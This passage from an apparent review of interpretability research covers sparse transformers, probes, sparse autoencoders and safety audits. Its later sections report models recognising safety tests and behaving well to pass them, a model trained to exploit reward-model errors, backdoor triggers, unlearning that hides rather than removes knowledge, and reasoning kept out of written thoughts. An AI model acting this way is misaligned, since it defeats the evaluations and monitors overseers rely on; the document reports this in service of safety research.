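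This supports the premise because engineers made the changes to improve learning, and readability came as a side effect. An earlier forum post, *the case for radical optimism about interpretability*, had suggested that larger or more robust networks tend to be easier to interpret. The post's explanation was that a network with too few neurons has to represent different concepts with the same neurons, but Cammarata says this did not happen in his small networks.

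However, the original InceptionV1 is a counterexample to the simple version of the premise. It was one of the best image classifiers of its day, but its last layer was close to unreadable. thezvi's *I Can See Everything* quotes Cammarata's list of reasons why a neuron might look polysemantic, including that the network learned poorly because of its architecture or training data. That explanation is reasonable for InceptionV1, but applying it to every unreadable network would make the premise impossible to refute.

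A fair test would use a measure of learning that doesn't depend on inspecting the neurons, such as error on new images, and then check whether the neurons become more readable as the error falls. People other than the original researcher would also need to judge the neurons. The 99–100% figure is so far one researcher's assessment of one image classifier. The last layer is also a favorable place to look in some respects, since its neurons feed directly into scores for named categories.

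An older study, Facebook AI's *Easy-to-interpret neurons may hinder learning in deep neural networks* (2020), was less encouraging. It examined class selectivity, a neuron's preference for one type of image, such as cats. Selective neurons arise naturally in training, but networks can perform well without them, and making neurons more selective can harm performance. This is a problem for anyone hoping to find a neuron for every category. It is much less of a problem for Cammarata's view, because a neuron that detects V shapes across cats, cars and flames has low class selectivity but is still easy to describe.

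### Facts that have no summary

A language model that performs well also has to store many facts. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied how a language model recalls which sport an athlete plays. They narrowed the lookup to a few early MLP layers but could not explain how the neurons there carried it out. They suggested that pure memorization may not have meaningful intermediate steps, because one athlete's sport doesn't help predict another's.

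Suppose 1,000 athletes each play one of three sports, with no pattern in who plays what. Recording one athlete's sport takes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, so recording all 1,000 takes about 1,585 bits, and no general rule can shorten that. A network that gives every athlete's sport correctly must contain that much information in some form, and training it further lengthens the description of what it has learned.

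This limits how short an explanation can be more than how readable it can be. Each line of a phone book is clear, even though the book can't be summarized. Researchers could describe part of a model as a lookup table from athletes to sports, and list the entries if someone needed them. If a model had memorized 10 million facts at 10 bits each, the full list would take about 12.5 megabytes, roughly the text of a dozen long novels. People could search it without reading all of it.

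Many neurons in a network contribute to each fact it stores, and each neuron contributes to many facts, so there may be no natural way to separate the facts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's principle covers only the knowledge that lets a model generalize, but they acknowledge that models sometimes also memorize answers or rely on a collection of faulty rules of thumb.

### Concepts that people lack

People already understand many of the concepts a network uses and can learn others with some effort. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a concept "alien" if it matters to the network's behavior but nobody could translate it into human terms. A few minor alien concepts would do little harm, but if they were common or central, interpretability would fail for the systems that outperform people.

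It's hard to see how anyone could count the neurons that no human idea describes. When researchers can't describe a neuron, they may not yet have found the right idea, or there may be no idea within human reach, and both cases look the same in an experiment. Cammarata's neuron for "pr" seemed like an arbitrary mixture until he decoded the strings that activated it. His experience is a reason to keep trying, but it can't show that every remaining neuron will turn out to have a description.

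The premise can also fail when people train a network against an interpretability tool, because the network can learn to keep an unwanted behavior in a form that the tool no longer detects.

### Training a transformer to be readable

The methods described so far explain existing networks, but researchers can also choose an architecture that is easier to interpret. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers in which almost all the weights are zero. In the sparsest, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. A neuron that could take input from 2,000 numbers in the residual stream then takes input from about two, which makes it harder to spread a concept over many places.

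An OpenAI team trained the models on Python code. After each ordinary training step, they kept only the weights with the largest magnitudes in each matrix and set the rest to zero. For example, if a matrix may keep two of its four weights, then 0.9, −0.05, 0.02 and −1.3 become 0.9, 0, 0 and −1.3. Training starts with all the weights in use and gradually tightens the limit. A weight that has been set to zero can return if a later step makes it large enough. The models' activations are also mildly sparse, with about one in four nonzero.

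To test whether this helped, the team wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the right answer. They replaced everything outside the circuit with its average over the training text, a strict test that Gao has recommended elsewhere. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models with a similar loss on general code. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance on the task.

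### How the model closes a string

One of these circuits is small enough to describe completely. A Python string must close with the same kind of quote that opened it, single or double, so the model has to store which kind was used.

In the first MLP layer, one neuron becomes positive at an opening quote of either kind, so it detects quotes. Another becomes positive at a double quote and negative at a single quote, so it records the type. Much later, an attention head uses the detector to decide where to look and the type to decide what to copy. These are the steps for a short string with a double quote, using invented numbers:

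| Token | Quote detector | Quote type | Attention from the last token | Amount copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| print | 0 | 0 | 0.7% | 0 |
| (" | 1 | 1 | 98.0% | 0.98 |
| hello | 0 | 0 | 0.7% | 0 |
| world | 0 | 0 | 0.7% | 0 |

The last token has a constant query, here 5, which the head multiplies by the detector's value at each token to get scores of 0, 5, 0 and 0. The head converts these scores into shares of attention by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum, so the quote gets e⁵/(e⁵ + 3) ≈ 98%. The copied total is then 0.98, which makes the model close the string with a double quote. If the opening quote were single, its type would be −1 and the total −0.98, so the model would close the string with a single quote.

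The circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections. Each node is a neuron, a channel in an attention head, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. The circuit's main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, including these nine. The team hopes 41 is few enough that people could trace circuits like this without choosing a task first.

Another circuit shows that such an explanation can predict mistakes. To decide whether to close a list with one bracket or two, the model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, then checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. Two open brackets in 20 tokens give an average of 0.10, and one gives 0.05. But two in 40 tokens also give 0.05, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. The complete model did make this mistake on long lists, as did dense models of similar ability.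 Putting an unmatched bracket in a comment before a flat list could also make the model close the list with two brackets.

These are among the best explanations of any part of a language model, but they cover very simple behavior. The team chose three circuits to study by hand because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. The bracket circuit has 283 connections to the rest of the network, and components left out of the short description add 1,217 more. Some nodes also affect behavior outside the task.

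### The price of sparsity

For a model of a given size, making the weights sparser makes circuits smaller but predictions worse, which suggests that good performance doesn't reliably lead to readability. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights gives both smaller circuits and better predictions, so increasing model size partly reduces the tradeoff.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues expect better methods to reduce this, but they doubt that networks with such scattered connections will ever approach the efficiency of dense ones. A year later, Barez and colleagues reported that it was still a challenge to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

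If people explain only the networks they use, and use only those that perform best for the money, then weight-sparse transformers, the most readable architecture, do not need explaining.

Gao and colleagues therefore tried to link sparse models to ordinary ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model. Before every attention and MLP layer, they added small translators called bridges, which convert the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back. During training, they also ran hybrids that start in one model and continue in the other, and penalized the sparse model if the final predictions differed from the dense model's.

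The team then changed the quote type from double to single in a four-layer sparse model and used the bridge to apply that change to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A similar edit to a signal for lines that should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These results suggest that the two models hold some of the same information in corresponding places, but they don't show that the dense model computes with it in the same way. The same doubt applies to transcoders. Gao and colleagues suggest using bridges for narrow subjects such as deception or refusal, which would take less compute than imitating everything a frontier model does.

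Later work supports the method. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, but that this is not true of dense models.

Not every kind of sparsity helps, though. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, removed weights from a vision transformer that had already been trained densely. The pruned circuits contained far fewer weights, but only because the whole model did. They had no fewer nodes than before and shared just as many parts with each other. Fine-tuning the dense model without pruning it changed most other measures of interpretability about as much as pruning did. Gao and colleagues imposed sparsity during training, which may be why their circuits became simpler, though the two studies also differ in their models and data.

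### When the best architecture changes

The argument from performance applies to whichever architectures currently perform best, so the networks that need to be explained change over time. InceptionV1 dates from 2014, and Cammarata published his account of a readable version in 2026. By then, most of the field's attention had shifted to transformers, and many of the leading ones were mixtures of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs.

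Different methods depend on different parts of the architecture:

| Method | What it relies on | What a mixture of experts changes |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | A list of activations | Little, if the list comes from the residual stream |
| Reading neurons | A nonlinear function that acts on each neuron separately | Researchers see a neuron only on tokens that the router sends to its expert |
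| Attribution graphs | MLP layers that a transcoder can imitate | The transcoder has to imitate the router's choices as well |
| Weight components | Matrices that split into a few useful pieces per input | Most of the matrices are already idle on any given token |

The router creates a new difficulty because its selection of experts can change abruptly. Suppose three experts get scores of 2.1, 2.0 and 0.3, and only the highest-scoring one runs. Raising the middle score by 0.2 switches to an expert with different weights. Methods that estimate a part's importance from the effect of tiny changes would miss this switch. Researchers could hold the router's selection fixed, as attribution graphs do with attention, but that would not explain why the router selected those experts.

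The move from dense models to mixtures of experts has so far hampered neuron reading less than one might have expected. Cammarata reports that the two kinds of model look roughly similar, including models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3. However, an expert's neurons look selective partly because the router selects which inputs reach them, so a method can appear to succeed on mixtures of experts for a different reason than on dense models.

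Mixtures of experts might even help. Nearly all their weights are nonzero, so they are not weight-sparse, but each token uses only some of those weights. Gao and colleagues think this could reduce the pressure to overlap computations, and would like to combine mixtures of experts with sparse weights. That might also reduce the compute required, which would matter more than any other improvement to the method.

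A larger change could move important steps outside the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that interpretability explains models, whereas people interact with systems that may combine several models with tools and repeated reasoning. What such a system does can depend on information stored outside the model, which a feature inside the model only points to. If these systems perform best, a complete explanation of each network would still not explain how the networks interact.

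The similarities that Simon and colleagues describe give some hope that knowledge can carry over across these changes. Convolutional networks and transformers reach similar accuracy on images when they have similar data, computation and training. If they also learn similar features, a catalog of features could remain useful after the architecture it came from is replaced, though researchers would have to rebuild the tools that find those features and test how they connect.

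## What the parts have been good for in large models

Nobody has completely decomposed a large model, so for now the parts are useful only for tasks where a partial picture is enough. It can be enough for finding a problem, because an investigator needs only a clue that leads to it, and a wrong clue only wastes time. Fixing the problem takes more understanding, because an engineer has to know what to change in the network and what else the change will affect. Ruling a problem out requires an account of the network complete enough to show that the problem is absent.

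### Sparse autoencoders against a simple probe

The simplest tool for finding something inside a model is a linear probe. Researchers record the activations h on prompts that have some property and on prompts that lack it, then fit a list of weights w and a constant b so that

score = w · h + b

is positive when the property is present and negative when it is absent. An SAE probe uses the same formula but replaces h with the activations of a few dictionary entries. Since the entries are supposed to match concepts, a probe built from a handful of them should pick up fewer accidental patterns in its training examples and therefore do better on unfamiliar prompts.

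In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of this idea. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts to detect harmful intent in Gemma 2 9B, then tried them on 3,850 prompts from other collections. The new prompts included jailbreaks (wording meant to get around a model's refusals) not found in the training set. Some harmless prompts also contained dangerous text, for example in a request to repeat it in capital letters, so a probe couldn't succeed just by detecting dangerous words.

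The ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar prompts. A probe using one SAE entry couldn't fit the training set. With about 20 entries, the SAE probe did well on familiar prompts but did clearly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAE further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

The team also gave a linear probe the SAE's full reconstruction of the activations, and the probe still did significantly worse on unfamiliar prompts. The SAE had therefore discarded information about harmful intent that the original activations contained, which made it unsuitable for this task. It may have failed to learn the concept, or the model may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case a linear probe on the original activations succeeds by combining many concepts.

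The SAE entries did help in one respect, by revealing that the harmful and harmless training prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. The team removed these differences before comparing the probes. Removing them may have helped the linear probe, which could otherwise have relied on the brackets.

One negative result on one task isn't much evidence against a whole method, but others found similar results. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested SAE probes in difficult settings. The SAE probes beat simpler methods on some datasets, but adding them to a collection of those methods didn't consistently improve results. Simple methods were also about as good at exposing faulty datasets. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the same researchers warn that lower reconstruction error, the aim of much SAE research,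 may be a poor guide to how useful an SAE is.

### The turn to pragmatic interpretability

Smith and colleagues' team at Google DeepMind deprioritized SAE research after these results. The team went further in December 2025, announcing in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had stopped aiming for complete reverse engineering. It would instead choose problems that matter for safety and judge its methods by whether they solve those problems.

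One reason was disappointment with the earlier program. The dictionaries' errors showed no sign of disappearing. Models also compensate when parts are removed, as GPT-2's backup heads do, which makes ablations hard to interpret. Architectures designed to be readable seemed unlikely to become efficient enough for the largest models. The behavior people most wanted to understand increasingly involved long reasoning, tools and many rounds of interaction, which existing methods handle badly.

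The other reason was that models had become more interesting to study. Some now recognized tests or cheated on tasks, so researchers could try their methods on real cases of worrying behavior.

Google DeepMind recommends measuring progress with proxy tasks, such as discovering a goal someone planted in a model or predicting which change to a prompt will stop an unwanted behavior. It also recommends starting with the simplest methods and developing new ones only if those fail. Proxy tasks can mislead, however. A lie detector that responds only to explicit thoughts like "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a benchmark but miss any lie the model tells without such a thought.

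The team's main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. The model's rate of misaligned behavior on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had dropped to 0% because it had become much better at recognizing tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them.

Anthropic's researchers responded with steering, which means adding a direction to a model's activations, or subtracting one, while it runs. They derived the direction v from a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it:

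v = h(prompt A) − h(prompt B)
h ← h − αv

Here the two prompts differ in whether they suggest a test, and α sets the strength. Partly suppressing the model's awareness of being tested raised the rate of misaligned behavior to about 8%. SAEs did not provide a better direction, despite the effort researchers had put into them.

The case supports the pragmatic view, because the researchers repaired a broken safety test while understanding very little of the model. But the 8% is hard to interpret exactly, because the steering only partly removed the awareness and could also have caused misbehavior as a side effect. Google DeepMind acknowledges that a core difficulty is separating the misbehavior that steering reveals from the misbehavior it causes.

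Some readers of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* thought Google DeepMind's team was giving up too much. One commenter argued that scientific breakthroughs rarely come from plans chosen for their expected payoff within ten years, and that Newton and Darwin could not have justified their work this way. Another replied that most progress comes from small improvements, which could greatly reduce the risks from AI even if nothing "solves" the problem. The disagreement matters less if both kinds of work continue, and the team still considers full reverse engineering a reasonable bet for some researchers.

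A year later, Anthropic's interpretability team, long the best-known advocate of full decomposition, described a similar change. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It has recently spent much of its effort finding out why Claude models misbehaved in real incidents, including cyberattacks on people and systems.

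### Finding a planted goal

A blind audit tests whether people can find a problem in a model without knowing what it is. For one such audit in 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit known mistakes in reward models, the automated systems that score a model's answers during training. Four teams that knew nothing about this goal then looked for anything wrong with the model.

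Three teams found the goal. Their methods included sparse autoencoders (SAEs), attempts to provoke revealing behavior, and searches of the training data. The team that failed could only chat with the model and had no access to its weights or training data.

The exercise shows that access helps, but it is weaker evidence that SAEs help, because the successful teams had several tools. An ordinary search of the training data for passages with related meanings also worked well. Outsiders who audit a commercial model usually can't search its training data, so a method that works without the data would be more valuable.

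Two projects in 2026 came closer to that. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the model from Marks's exercise and a tool that describes activations in English. These agents found the root cause of the model's misalignment more effectively than agents with other tools. Some succeeded without the training data, which earlier automated auditors had needed.

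The other project, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. Some of the test models had hidden triggers for bad behavior, some had become broadly misaligned after narrow training, and others had picked up traits from seemingly unrelated data. The comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behavior from the weights. The method requires the original model, which is available for many open models but not when the developer releases only the final version.

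### Thoughts that a model doesn't write down

The tool that describes activations in English is a natural language autoencoder (NLA). Like an SAE, it compresses an activation and then tries to recover it, but the compressed form is a paragraph of text. One copy of the language model turns the activation h into a description z, and another copy turns the description back into an activation ĥ. Training reduces the error

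‖h − ĥ‖²

and the published versions capture 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. Nothing in this error requires the text to be readable or true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues kept it readable by first training both copies on ordinary summaries of text. They found that descriptions often get the theme right and the details wrong, such as naming a particular king when the passage mentions only the dynasty.

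A tool with this weakness can still help find problems, because investigators can check what it suggests. Anthropic used NLAs in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in other languages. In one such case, the NLA descriptions suggested that the model was representing the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which the prompts had been translated into English but the responses had not.

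NLAs also indicated that the model recognized tests without saying so. In one test, Opus 4.6 had the chance to blackmail an engineer who planned to shut it down. It refused. Its written reasoning didn't mention a test, but the NLA descriptions did. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, the NLAs detected unstated recognition at rates above 5% in 10 of 16 evaluations, while stated recognition was close to zero in most of them.

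Nobody can check those rates directly, because no independent record exists of what the model "believed", so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the rates changed as they should. The NLAs detected recognition more often in tests than in real use, and less often after the researchers rewrote test prompts to be more realistic. These results support the comparison between test prompts more strongly than any single percentage.

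Anthropic also found unspoken reasoning about grading when it examined training transcripts in its audit of Claude Mythos Preview. Such evidence is becoming more important because written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey cites the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the safety document published with the model. In it, Anthropic reports that the model is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

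In July 2026, Anthropic described another way to read unspoken content, the Jacobian lens. It gives every word in the vocabulary a direction in activation space, roughly

d(word) = average of ∂(score for the word at a later point) / ∂h

The direction shows which change in the current activation would, on average, make the model more likely to produce the word later. According to *The Test That Knows It Is a Test*, Popular Rationalism's commentary on the work, the researchers averaged over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens. Averaging separates concepts the model is generally ready to express from patterns that only help predict the next token. Anthropic calls the space of these concepts the J-space and describes it as a small workspace that many kinds of processing share.

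The evidence for a workspace comes from swapping concepts. When a model was continuing a Spanish passage, replacing its J-space representation of "Spanish" with "French" did not stop it from writing fluent Spanish. When the task was to name a famous author who wrote in the language of the passage, the same swap changed the answer. So the model used the J-space to answer the question but not for the more automatic task of continuing the text.

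Another experiment split a concept's representation into the parts inside and outside the J-space and scaled both to the same size. Inserting the inside part often changed what the model reported, while inserting the outside part had little effect. This is good evidence that the lens finds something the model uses. But most of the model's processing lies outside the J-space, so a monitor that reads only the J-space would miss a harmful habit as automatic as continuing in Spanish.

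### Neurons as detectors

Probes, SAEs and steering vectors need labeled examples or extra training. Shone and Dunlap tested whether a model's own neurons could be used for the same tasks without either. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons based on the passages that activated them most, automated descriptions of them, and the words the Jacobian lens associates with their outputs.

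These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labeled examples. They are therefore most useful when nobody has collected labeled examples yet. Someone who learns of a new kind of misuse could have a rough detector running the same day and replace it later with a trained classifier.

A neuron always writes along the same direction, so that direction can also serve as a steering vector. Neurons used this way changed a model's behavior about as well as trained steering methods did, and they needed no training data. This is a better result for neurons than the one on detection.

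### Fixes that hide the problem

Steering can change a behavior without repairing its cause. The emoticon edit in the small language model worked because a few pieces of the weights were devoted to emoticons, and many problems won't be confined to a few pieces like that.

Labels are also an unreliable guide to which feature to change. In a 2026 study, Anthropic collected ten groups of three to five features that appeared to mean nearly the same thing. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a given prompt when the researchers suppressed it. For "What is the color of a sapphire?", three features seemed to concern blue, but one turned out not to be specific to blue.

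Backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, are harder still. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They used a probe direction based on questions, which had been good at detecting the backdoors, but steering along it worked no better than steering in random directions. A direction derived from the trigger worked better, but a user who suspects a backdoor wouldn't know the trigger.

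Unlearning has the opposite difficulty, because it appears to work. These training methods are meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model while leaving its other abilities intact. Shone and Dunlap tested 23 public models that had undergone unlearning on 1,987 multiple-choice questions about knowledge relevant to cyberattacks. By the usual measure, unlearning had succeeded, since accuracy on these questions had fallen toward chance while general performance had held up.

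The researchers then compared the probabilities each model gave to the text of the possible answers. Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026) reports that 14 of the 23 models still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions the original model had answered correctly.

The neurons help explain how the methods lower the score:

| Methods | What changes inside the model | Effect on other text |
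|---|---|---|
| Those with the best standard scores | Certain neurons become 20 to 100 times more active on cybersecurity text, adding noise that disrupts the answer | These neurons stay weak |
| Gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR | The model seems to work out the answer in its middle layers, then suppresses it near the end | The damage spreads to other text too |

The methods that score best therefore act much like a backdoor triggered by cybersecurity text. In some of these models, restoring a small group of altered neurons recovered lost answers, while restoring randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect. Inc. Russia puts the size of that small group at a few dozen neurons out of about 460,000.

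Shone and Dunlap suspect that a method that truly removed the knowledge might do badly on current tests, because facts about cyberattacks share neurons with harmless knowledge. They suggest separating dangerous material from the rest when a model is first trained. Their study shows that a low score is poor evidence that a model has forgotten, but it didn't test whether the 14 models could help someone carry out an attack, which is much harder than ranking the right answer first.

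### Which tools take the network apart

Only some of these tools decompose a network in the sense of dividing it into parts that together reproduce what it does:

| Tool | What it provides | Does it decompose the network? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | A score for one chosen property | No |
| Steering vector | A way to strengthen or weaken one direction | No |
| Natural language autoencoder | A text description of one activation | No, it describes the activation as a whole |
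| Jacobian lens | Words the model is ready to express | Only into the J-space and everything else |
| Sparse autoencoder | A list of active dictionary entries | Yes, for activations at one point, with some error |
| Neurons | The activations and output directions of existing units | Yes, for the MLP layers, but each application uses only a few neurons |

Much of the practical success has come from tools that only read a signal. The Sonnet 4.5 audit needed only a single direction, and the best detector of harmful intent was a linear probe. NLAs found the faulty training data without identifying any of the model's parts. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* similarly concludes that feature dictionaries generally failed to beat simpler methods at practical work such as detecting lies.

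Decomposition has a clearer advantage when nobody knows what to look for. A probe can only find a property that someone thought to label, whereas a dictionary or a set of neurons can reveal unexpected ones, like the formatting differences in the harmful-intent dataset. Smith and colleagues still recommend SAEs for this kind of exploration. The unlearning study also needed parts to compare before and after unlearning, since a probe might have shown that the answers were still in the model but not which neurons were suppressing them.

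### The dispute over guarantees

Everything so far concerns problems that someone found. For the nine models in the unlearning study that didn't rank the right answers first, the same evidence doesn't show whether the knowledge is gone or just better hidden. A guarantee would require settling that question for every possible problem.

*Interview: Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* quotes Nanda as saying that the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out", and that he sees no realistic world in which researchers understand enough to give robust guarantees. One problem is dangerous combinations of neurons, which he raised when commenting on Cammarata's essay. Another is that the unexplained part of a model could be dangerous. If researchers explained 98% of the neurons in a model with a million, the remaining 20,000 could still include something dangerous.

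He is more optimistic about partial reading. The summary of his 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin suggests that picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should help, provided that other techniques fill the gaps. Repeated monitoring can fill only some of them. If a tool can read a concept and detects it 90% of the time, the chance of missing it on all ten of ten independent occasions is one in ten billion. If the concept is among the 10% that the tool can't read, repetition doesn't help, and a second method helps only if it can read concepts that the first can't.

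Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott go further, calling mechanistic interpretability misguided in a 2025 article. They argue that large models are too complex to reduce to simple mechanisms that people can grasp, and they prefer to study and control a model's high-level representations directly. In a comment under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Hendrycks called the team's change of course "entirely foreseeable" and criticized the field for letting one approach dominate for years.

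The successes of steering and probing fit this view quite well. The near-complete explanations of small networks count against its strongest form, although each of those networks did only one simple task. Hendrycks and Hiscott's objection also applies less to finding a particular fault than to explaining everything.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expected much more. In a 2025 essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he compared the goal to a brain scan for AI and said Anthropic aimed to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. Even meeting this ambitious target would not guarantee finding every problem. Anthropic's recent work has moved toward it mainly through tools that read activations. Its interpretability team has turned away from full decomposition, which once seemed the natural way to reach the target.

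Cammarata still hopes for a complete map of the network, partly because he thinks "deception" is too crude a category to search for. In his view, deception probably has smaller building blocks that matter for safety, and people will only learn what they are by mapping the network. If so, a probe trained on examples of deception could miss forms that use different blocks. This is a good argument for making the map, but someone would still have to show that it captures everything important, including combinations of blocks.

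People outside the field were quick to say what success would bring. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* describes a possible future in which engineers could switch off the parts of a model responsible for cheating or deception and monitor deployed models with something close to a perfect brain scan. It also cautions that Cammarata may be wrong, or may be right about neurons but wrong about what follows. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon predicted that even Eliezer Yudkowsky would have to lower his estimate of the probability that AI leads to catastrophe.

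IBTimes UK reports that Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on the dangers of AI, replied with a parable instead of accepting the essay's conclusions. According to the newsletter thezvi, his reaction suggests that his p(doom) fell slightly, "but not all that much".
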